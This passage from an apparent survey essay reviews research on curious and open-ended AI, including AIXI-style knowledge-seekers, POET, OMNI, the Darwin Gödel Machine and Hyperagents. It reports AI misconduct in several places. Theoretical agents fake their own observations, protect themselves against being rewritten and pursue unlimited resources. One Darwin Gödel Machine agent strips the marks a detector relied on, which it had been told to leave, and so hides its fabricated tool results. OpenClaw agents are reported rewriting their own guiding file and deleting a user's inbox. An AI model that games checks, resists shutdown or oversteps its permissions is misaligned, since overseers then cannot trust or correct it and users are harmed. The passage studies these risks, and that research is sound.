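Without the noise tile, the results depended on the agents' initial knowledge. When they had a map of the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was, finding it removed all their uncertainty. The information-seeker then had nothing left to learn and moved at random. The entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. Aslanides (2016) reports in his thesis, *AIXIJS*, that the entropy-seekers also collected far more points on average than an agent designed to collect points, and that he had no good explanation for that agent's poor performance.

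When the agents had no map, the information-seeker explored much more of the maze than the entropy-seekers did. It was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every reachable tile, because a little uncertainty remained about which tiles held dispensers.

### Proofs about exploration

The proofs cover far larger worlds than these mazes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises the main ones. In any computable world without randomness, both kinds of knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in the long run they do as well, by their own measure, as an agent in the same position that had known the world from the start. So an agent that has fallen down a well still counts as optimal if no agent could do better from the bottom of the well.

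The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only how well its own way of acting turns out. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves the information-seeker's result for worlds that include randomness. It also shows that the agent does not mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never leave.

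AIXI's problem is that it has to give up reward to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small case that can be pictured as a choice between two levers. One always gives half a point. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and a full point from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this step will never come. An agent that seeks reward and values each step at nine tenths of the one before should try the second lever at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the lever will ever give a point at only 1 in 103, and it expects to lose more reward than it gains by trying again. It never tries the lever again, even if the lever would have started giving points at step 101.

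A knowledge-seeker in the same position loses nothing by trying the second lever, because it doesn't value half a point and can learn nothing from the first lever. It would keep trying the second lever until it produced a reward. As Aslanides and colleagues put it, the usual trade-off between exploring and exploiting collapses into exploring alone. A knowledge-seeker must still choose between learning a little now and learning more later, and that choice matters for safety.

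### The delusion box

Any agent that cares about its observations might find it easier to fake them than to act in the world to get the ones it wants. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", which lets the agent write a small program to alter its observations before they arrive. A robot that taped a photograph over its own camera would be doing the same thing.

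They compared four agents. A reward-seeker uses the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. If P is the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ is the average reward it could earn without using one (with 1 as the maximum), it will be using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, that value is two thirds. An agent built to reach a certain goal uses the box to fake the observations that would count as success. An agent built to predict correctly uses it to make its observations predictable. Aslanides saw the reward-seeker's behaviour in his maze, where one tile let the agent alter itself so that everything it perceived was maximally rewarding. Once that tile came within its six-step planning range, the agent stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile.

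The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box. Its score depends on how many possible worlds its experience rules out, and observations it wrote itself would look the same in every world that contains such a box, so they would rule out none of those worlds. Using the box would also hide the real world, where there is more to learn. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting Musk's claim that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to be free of delusion.

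Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a theorem. They make it for an ideal agent that already knows how its world works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. Their knowledge-seeker also seeks entropy, and the worlds they consider have no randomness. If the box could display truly random noise, an entropy-seeker would have a good reason to use it, but an information-seeker would not. The argument also doesn't give either agent a reason to be honest with others.

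Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could effectively die. Given a delusion box, the reward-seeker acted only to survive, because it would keep receiving fake rewards as long as its program stayed unaltered. The knowledge-seeker also protected itself, since it could not choose informative actions if its program was overwritten, but survival alone gave it no new knowledge, so it still had to investigate. They concluded that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence. Their standard was whether an agent does what its designers specified, not whether the specification is good for people.

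### Exploration and destruction

Investigating can be dangerous. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and studied reward-seekers that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable world. They showed that in a dangerous world, such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated.

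The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent tries something a finite number of times, say 50, and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the 51st try brings maximum reward for ever. An agent that never makes that try does badly in that world, so it isn't guaranteed to become optimal everywhere. An agent that does have the guarantee must therefore try everything, over and over. Now suppose that one of the things it can try carries at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The probability of surviving 100 tries is about 37 percent, the probability of surviving 500 is below 1 percent, and the agent never stops trying. It can escape only if the opportunity goes away. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, on the grounds that an agent in the real world that could no longer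 do anything fatal would have lost most of its abilities. (A hospital that takes a patient's pens away, they note, does so because a pen is enough to do harm.)

One of them had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable world in advance. It also assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, although their conclusion holds for the existing agents of this type without it. Finally, it assumes that a chance of destruction, no smaller than some fixed probability, keeps recurring in situations that a program could recognise. The theorem describes what happens in unlimited time, so it does not predict when this will happen. It does not apply to AIXI,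 because AIXI may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable given the alternative.

It also applies to any event, not only the agent's own destruction, which gave the paper its title. If the agent remains able to burn down a particular city, it will eventually do so.

The theorem doesn't cover a pure knowledge-seeker, though two of the agents it does cover, BayesExp and Inq, explore by the same rule. A pure knowledge-seeker has a reason for caution that they lack, because being destroyed would stop it from learning anything more. This fits the proof that it avoids inescapable traps. But it can only avoid dangers it has grounds to suspect, and it protects only itself and its sources of information, so harm to others matters to it only if something worth studying is destroyed. Its caution should also fade over time, since a sensible knowledge-seeker would save its most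 dangerous experiments for last, when it has little else left to learn.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that an agent leave exploration to someone else. Cohen puts this more bluntly in an informal summary, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor, who could be a human, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and no longer needs to hand over control.

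### Whether a knowledge-seeker would gather resources without limit

A reward-seeker has an obvious use for power. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to take control of the reward itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. A knowledge-seeker has no reward to seize, but it might still want energy, instruments and computing power, depending on how far ahead it looks.

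Suppose an agent has one telescope, which yields 1 bit of information a day. Building another takes 100 days, during which the agent observes nothing. If it cares about the next 150 days, it should use the telescope it has. If it cares about the next 1,000, it will learn 1,000 bits that way, 1,800 if it first builds a second telescope, and 3,000 if it builds four or five extra ones. If it cares about the next million days, it should build about 5,000. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker counts only what it will know at one point in the future, so it would spend years learning almost nothing if the equipment it built in that time let it know more by then. To build and use telescopes, it needs metal and power, and it has to avoid being switched off. So far, it has the same reasons as a paperclip maker to acquire resources and prevent shutdown, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

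An agent that seeks only knowledge can run out of things to learn, whereas an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always gain by making more. Cohen and colleagues point out that BayesExp and Inq have only a finite amount of information to gain if their initial uncertainty is finite. For the agent with a map of the maze, the dispenser could be in any of 100 places, so it had less than 7 bits of information to gain, and nothing more to learn after that.

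The limit on available information does little to limit the resources the agent would use, though. The last facts about a world are likely to take the most resources to learn, as in particle physics, where each new question seems to need a bigger machine. Suppose only a thousandth of a bit remains, and getting it would take the whole output of a power station. The agent would take all the electricity because it has no other use for it. A person would stop because they want other things too. Developers could make the agent stop by penalizing it for using energy or by shortening its planning horizon, but then it would no longer want only knowledge, and someone would have had to decide how much knowledge is worth.

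The other difference is that using something up can destroy information. A paperclip maker would clear a forest as soon as it needed the metal in the ground. A knowledge-seeker would have reason to survey the forest first, and to leave it alone for as long as watching it taught more than whatever it could build on the land. That is a real brake, but it works by comparison, and it weakens as the forest becomes familiar. (Whether people would fare better than the forest is the subject of a later section.)

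Even the knowledge-seeker's resistance to the delusion box has a drawback. A reward-seeker with a perfect delusion box wants only to protect the box and itself. That could take a great deal of resources, but the agent has no other interest in the world. A knowledge-seeker, by contrast, has to keep investigating the world. As long as there is much left to learn and it looks far enough ahead, I expect it to gather resources without any natural limit and behave like other single-minded maximisers.

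Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity leads to power more directly than this. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Their version penalizes the gap between how the agent acts and the best way to act. They show that this penalty also appears in a standard approximation of empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's choices affect what it later observes. As the agent improves, the gap closes and its approximate empowerment rises. They conclude that an agent would seek control even where it brought no extra reward. Given two regions with equal short-term rewards, the agent would choose the one with more available actions.

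The mathematics supports less than that. Hayashi and Takahashi's approximation equals the agent's true influence minus the gap, so closing the gap makes the approximation accurate without increasing the agent's influence. For a prisoner in a locked cell, for example, the approximation could be accurate at zero. They also treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same drive, although information gain fades as the agent learns and empowerment does not. Their paper has no experiments, and its agent still maximises reward. The telescope argument is informal, but it makes a stronger case that a pure knowledge-seeker would want resources, because it requires only that the agent has a long horizon and that equipment helps it learn.

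### What the idealised setting leaves out

AIXI is defined as having unlimited computing power, so the theory gives it no reason to seek more. A real machine can learn only what it can work out from its data, so a knowledge-seeking one would have the same reason to acquire processors as telescopes. Leike and Hutter showed that a program's answers can eventually settle on those of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker, but nobody running the program could tell when they had.

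The theory also takes the agent's starting beliefs as given, and these determine what the agent can be curious about. Two agents in the maze used the same formula and differed only in their starting beliefs, but one lost interest once it had found the dispenser, while the other was still checking tiles at step 200.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point. Wyeth and Hutter discuss interpreting this as the agent's chance of dying, in which case a designer has to decide how to value a life that ends. If death counts as zero from then on, agents whose rewards are always negative become suicidal. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has a utility that runs from −1 to 0, so under that convention it would rather die than learn anything. Adding 1 to every score would make it prefer to live, though by any ordinary description it would be just as curious as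 before.

Finally, the theory assumes that the agent has the goal in the formula. According to the LessWrong post *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, safety research based on AIXI deals with the problems that remain once a system pursues the signal it was trained on. Developers of neural networks first have to get their systems to pursue that signal.

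## Systems that learn without a fixed goal

Every agent described so far has had a goal, even if that goal was knowledge. Researchers who study open-endedness try to do without one by building processes that keep producing new tasks, skills or designs, with no end point chosen in advance. Their model is biological evolution, which produced giraffes, caterpillars and human brains, none of which was a goal.

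Open-endedness is a property of a whole process, whereas a curiosity reward is a number that one agent earns for one experience. The process may contain many agents, the worlds they act in, and a rule for deciding which agents and worlds to keep, but none of the agents has to be curious. Open-ended systems bear on the case for curious AI because they seem to offer a readiness to take on new goals that a curiosity reward doesn't.

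### A definition with an observer in it

For a long time, an open-ended system usually meant one that endlessly produces new and interesting things, which is hard to test. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more exact definition. A system produces a series of artifacts of any kind, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches the series and tries to predict later artifacts. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

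Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be a later item in the series that was harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict later items.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after reading ten papers the student would wrongly predict 20 percent of the details of paper 11 and 60 percent of the details of paper 30. The series is novel if there is always a later paper that the student would predict even less accurately. If reading papers 11 to 29 reduces the error on paper 30 to 25 percent, the student is also learning.

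The noisy TV fails the test because static is as hard to predict tomorrow as it is today, so the prediction error never grows and there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the TV to unrelated random channels, each switch may bring novelty, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them. The observer also determines what counts as interesting by choosing which prediction errors matter. The student, for example, ignores errors about the font used in the designs.

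### AlphaGo and AdA

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues treat its successive versions as the artifacts. Expert players could not predict its moves but got better by studying them, and later versions still beat players who had studied the earlier ones. This made AlphaGo open-ended for an expert. An observer who already knew perfect play would not have found it novel, and an average player would eventually have become unable to learn from it.

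The program also had many weaknesses. Researchers later beat rebuilt versions of it using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can keep surprising experts even when it has left large parts of a problem unexplored.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a broader case, an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA acts in a simulated 3D world where each task has a goal and its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Some of the rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each and remembers the earlier ones.

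Most random tasks would be too hard or too easy to teach AdA anything, so the training program selected tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. One method compared AdA's score with that of a player that did nothing, to throw out tasks AdA couldn't learn from. Another kept an archive of the tasks where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible play. After training, AdA could work out new tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

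AdA was open-ended for a while to a human watching its abilities grow. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was not large enough. They expect that ten times more computing would almost certainly have ended the novelty. DeepMind had put the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰, while Hughes and colleagues give 25 billion. Either way, the number of tasks was a poor guide to how long AdA would keep surprising an observer.

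Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had fully learned the patterns in that text would learn nothing new from the model. They concede that the argument weakens when developers keep retraining a model on new data, including data from its own interactions with the world.

### How a goal can get in the way

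If a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it gets to the exit, it will enter a dead end right beside the exit and stay there, because leaving would first take it further from the exit.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised, rewards robots in a maze for behaving differently from earlier robots, not for reaching the exit. The program keeps an archive of past behaviour, such as where each robot ended up, and breeds from the robots that differ most from it. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, going there is no longer rewarded, so the search spreads through the rest of the maze and a robot eventually reaches the exit. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the method first proved effective on misleading mazes and two-legged walking.

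From this, Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, drew the general lesson that the steps toward an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal will discard them. Wang and colleagues describe a program called the Innovation Engine that supports the point. It evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would classify as many kinds of object, and it tested each new picture in every category. A good picture in one category often descended from pictures in seemingly unrelated categories.

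The argument for novelty search is strongest where the measure of progress is misleading, as in the maze. If moving closer to the exit does bring the agent nearer to escape, aiming for the exit is quicker. Novelty can also be misleading, because an agent can score highly by producing many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Even without a fixed destination, novelty search follows a fixed rule, because a person has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Most later systems brought goals back in some form.

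### Growing the problems along with the solutions

A maze with nothing left to discover ends even a novelty search. POET gets round this by inventing new problems while it solves the old ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses, in a loop with three parts:

1. POET makes altered copies of existing courses, with changes such as wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It keeps those that look hard enough to be a challenge but not hopeless.
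2. It trains a separate walker for each course by trying many small random changes to the walker's neural network and moving towards the ones that help.
3. From time to time it tries walkers out on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's network takes over.

A single run produced many different courses and walkers that could cross them. Wang and colleagues could not get walkers to solve the hardest courses by training on them directly or through a direct series of gradually harder courses. Transferring walkers between courses proved essential, which fits the idea that useful steps can come from unexpected places.

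An earlier method evolved mazes and maze-solvers together, but it kept a new maze only if an existing solver could get through it. POET also keeps problems that no agent can solve yet, if a little training would probably be enough to solve them.

Hughes and colleagues expect POET to run out of novelty once its walkers can handle every terrain that its course generator can produce. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization. POET's variety also comes from the collection as a whole, since each walker is a specialist trained to do well on one course. No walker chose its course or set itself a new aim.

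### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

When there are enough possible tasks, even a system that looks only for tasks it can learn will spend time on uninteresting ones. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Each new arrangement takes a little learning, so a reward for learning progress would keep the agent doing it. They argue that every simple formula for interestingness has a loophole like this, and that developers should instead use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Such a model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people found interesting or boring.

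OMNI first estimates how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent can already do and prompts it to predict which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the chance of training on it by 0.001.

The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks from the game, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and added 90 dull variations (such as "collect 7 wood") and 1,023 tasks that the agent would always fail. An agent making equal progress on all the learnable tasks would spend 86 percent of its training on the dull variations without the language model's advice, and less than 1 percent with it.

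| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned in Crafter | Of the 15 interesting ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent trained with OMNI, which uses a language model's advice, even learned more of the dull tasks, though it rarely practised them. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, OMNI learned 8 tasks, while the other two methods learned 1 and 4. OMNI also learned the most in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. There, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had done them.

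The language model did almost as well as a judge that knew which tasks Zhang and colleagues had labelled interesting. This result is less impressive because the dull tasks were mostly repetitions, and later combinations and rewordings, of the interesting ones. Recognising a repetition is easier than predicting which strange idea will matter in ten years.

OMNI's standard for which tasks are interesting comes from people, but this doesn't mean that its agent is interested in people. A separate program judges which tasks are interesting. The agent receives a point for completing whatever task it is given, so it would work just as hard if that program assigned it boring ones.

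### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. In practice, almost no useful change can be proved to be an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that tells the model how to read, edit and run files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own program. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

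When the system chooses a parent, it favours agents that score well and have few offspring. In a simple version of this rule, an agent that solves 40 percent of the problems and has eight offspring gets a weight of 40/8, or 5. One that solves 30 percent and has two offspring gets 15, so the system picks it three times as often. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked, since a weak one may have stronger descendants.

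After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains are more informative than the scores themselves. The agents had invented better tools for editing files and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent scored 19 percent and the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent.

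Removing either the archive or the self-modification made the system perform worse. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench included two that had scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have dropped them.

The cheating happened in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake command and a fake result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they had the program mark every real use of a tool and checked whether the model copied those marks into its own text. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after two modifications by removing the marks, which it had been told to leave alone. The detector then found nothing, but the model could still invent results. Zhang and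 colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

The system searched widely for designs, but its measure of success was fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve too, so that self-improvement is no longer tied to one objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

### The successors of 2026

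The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. The same lead author, Jenny Zhang, and a team mostly at Meta removed it in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They put the part of an agent that does tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program. The agent can edit all of this program, so it can also improve the way it makes improvements.

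Hyperagents did about as well at coding as the earlier system and also worked in other fields. When predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the best agents typically reached 71 percent accuracy, against 63 percent for a human-designed reviewer program. The first agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Some hyperagents began keeping notes across generations. One note described version 55 as the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and version 64 as better balanced, and listed combining them as the next step.

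To test whether this skill was general, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They first kept the part that makes improvements fixed and ran it for 50 rounds. The practised hyperagents went from 0 to 63 percent accuracy, while inexperienced ones typically stayed at zero. But when both groups could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the practised group reached 64 percent and the other 61, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice helped the hyperagents improve sooner, but it isn't clear that it raised the accuracy they could eventually reach.

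Other groups have changed different parts of the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two examples. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like hyperagents "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues, who developed hyperagents, write that they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement. The tasks, the language model and the tests were fixed, as was the rule for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. Partly for safety, Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the tests or how parents were chosen.

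### What the observer guarantees

Musk argues that the AI would find people interesting. Hughes and colleagues' definition instead requires that people find the AI's products interesting, so a system can meet it without having any interest in the people who are watching.

Learnability guarantees little, even about a system's products. It requires people's predictions to improve as they see more, but not to become accurate, so an observer whose error falls from 95 to 94 percent is learning. The observer also predicts artifacts, not motives. A series of increasingly ingenious computer break-ins could be both novel and learnable for a security expert.

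Open-ended processes don't inherently favor harmless results. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mentions Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs evolved. Parasites soon appeared, followed by others that lived off them.

People can also lose the ability to follow an open-ended system. Hughes and colleagues describe someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. The series is open-ended for that reader until their memory is full. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule makes less sense than it would have before. If an AI became too hard for its human observers to follow in this way, it would no longer be open-ended for them, but it could still continue. Hughes and colleagues' definition also allows machines as observers, including the system itself, as when AlphaGo played its earlier versions.

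Hughes and colleagues want human observers to come first where safety is concerned, and they say that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that people cannot understand or direct. These are demands on the designers, and a system can meet the definition of open-endedness without satisfying them.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues explain why designers' wishes are harder to build into open-ended systems than into other AI systems. They distinguish what a designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, which is nearly the same as what they hope for. Someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce intelligence can only set up conditions that they guess will lead to it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy.

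Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if somebody had run it to produce a beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who want food and sex and have learned to get around the original incentive with birth control. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including love, justice and intellectual life, exists because people outgrew what evolution rewarded. AI safety researchers mostly try to prevent an AI from outgrowing what its designers reward, but people who work on open-ended systems may sometimes want this to happen.

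People approve of humanity's departure from evolution's incentives, but they judge it by the values it produced, so the example is less reassuring about AI than it seems. Developers of an AI would be in evolution's position. If their agents outgrew what training rewarded, the agents might also approve of the result, regardless of how it affected the developers.

Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They write that safety may depend on whether the agents would recognise the moral worth of humans, and that this in turn may depend on how likely evolution was to produce something like human morality, and on whether there are objective moral truths that a reasoning agent would discover. Neither question has an agreed answer. (Whether such an agent could still fix on one trivial aim is the subject of the next section.)

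Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads left the pest alone and wrecked the local ecology. The fox breeders could inspect every generation before choosing the parents of the next, whereas nobody could remove the toads once they had spread. That suggests an open-ended process is easier to control while it is contained, as Zhang and colleagues' coding agents were.

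Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would measure how much control is possible. One would stop a search partway, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the copies diverge. Another would have a search find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. The second is hard because a search normally identifies dangerous behaviours by trying them.

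### Safe now and safe later

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that safety has to come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. Their formal point concerns time. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A does, and let M_t be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

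and the observer accepts it if it is no greater than some limit ε. A safety certificate fails over time if an artifact at t′ passes and a later one, at t*, doesn't:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε, but R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose a system designs molecules. A laboratory might check the next hundred and find the risk acceptable, but it would still know little about the ten-thousandth, which may be of a kind no one has thought of yet.

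The inequality describes one way open-ended systems could fail, but doesn't prove that they will. Novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. A system could keep writing more surprising sonnets indefinitely without crossing the limit. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula for alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

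The formula also leaves out the worst case, in which the observer estimates a low risk for the later artifact and is wrong. Both risks in the formula are estimates that the observer makes at time t, so it covers only dangers that an observer who looked far enough ahead would already see. Novelty makes the observer more likely to underestimate the risk, which is the stronger reason to repeat safety tests as a system changes.

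The examples come from reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people let act on their accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file that guides its behaviour. The agent's owner noticed two weeks later that its behaviour had changed. Users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its settings, prompts and memory without asking.

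In another case, an agent had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the conversation record and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent had not rewritten anything, and any agent that works for a long time with limited memory could fail the same way.

Sheth and colleagues describe such agents as forerunners of open-ended AI. The SOUL.md case supports their argument better than the lost email does, because a test on the first day would have covered instructions that the agent was no longer following two weeks later.

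They also propose that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which gaining on two sides always means losing something on the third. They illustrate this with OpenClaw's rapid growth, during which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-ons. They do not derive the trade-off, and AlphaGo is a counterexample because it was fast and novel and endangered nobody. The trade-off is plausible where the artifacts can do damage and people need time to check them.

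Proposed remedies include limits on how much an artifact may differ from the last one, quick automatic checks that pass doubtful cases to a person, and overseers that evolve along with the system. An evolving overseer raises the original problem again, because people would have to keep checking that it still cares about the right things.

### Open-ended search as a safeguard

Hughes and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that people will need open-ended discovery to cope with advanced AI, because nobody can list in advance every way a superhuman system might go wrong. Societies have dealt with increasingly capable people by inventing new norms and institutions as problems came up. On this view, new kinds of AI failure likewise require a process that keeps finding new kinds of defence, and holding back discovery would hold back those defences too.

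Sheth and colleagues partly agree. They point out that open-ended methods can already generate varied attacks for testing ordinary models, and they suggest using these methods to automate research into how models work. But they argue that a method that finds unexpected defences can also produce unexpected failures.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run to reduce fake tool results is a small test of both views. The aim was to make a model more trustworthy, and the search found a partial fix that its designers had not thought of. It also found a way to defeat the detector, which scored higher than the partial fix. Zhang and colleagues could tell the two apart because each code change was short and they read it. *Hyperagents* warns that later systems may change faster than people can audit them.

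## Whether curiosity keeps an AI from pursuing a narrow goal

The coding agents that rewrote their own programs changed their tools and methods but kept trying to score well on tests that people had chosen. Many supporters of curious AI expect a more capable AI to question its goals as well. They argue that an AI would have to be very inventive to threaten humanity, and that to invent, it would have to explore, criticise its own ideas and tire of the ones that lead nowhere. In their view, it would eventually criticise its goals too, so it would lose interest in making paperclips long before it could turn the Earth into them.

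### The case that an inventive mind outgrows its goal

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. He argues that nobody can tell in advance which ideas this search will need, so to be able to understand anything, a mind must be free to consider any idea, including ideas about what to aim for. On this account, a thinking machine would invent, criticise and replace its own goals.

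Deutsch contrasts an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a chess program. He argues that since Alan Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, programmers have improved such programs by limiting the moves they consider more and more tightly to those likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move, invent a new game, or refuse to play. Deutsch adds that fanaticism makes a mind less capable, because a mind that has to put all its creativity into one aim copes badly with unforeseen difficulties, and a war against humanity would involve many of them.

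Deutsch gave an example to the psychologist Steven Pinker in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In 1900, nobody who wanted plentiful electricity by 2000 would have thought to look for it in the uranium atom, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker could see why an inventive machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked why its goals should also be unlimited. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals, such as whether to work on steam engines, electrochemistry or solar power, and needs values to choose between them. He said a system that could never change its values would eventually exhaust everything they allowed and get stuck.

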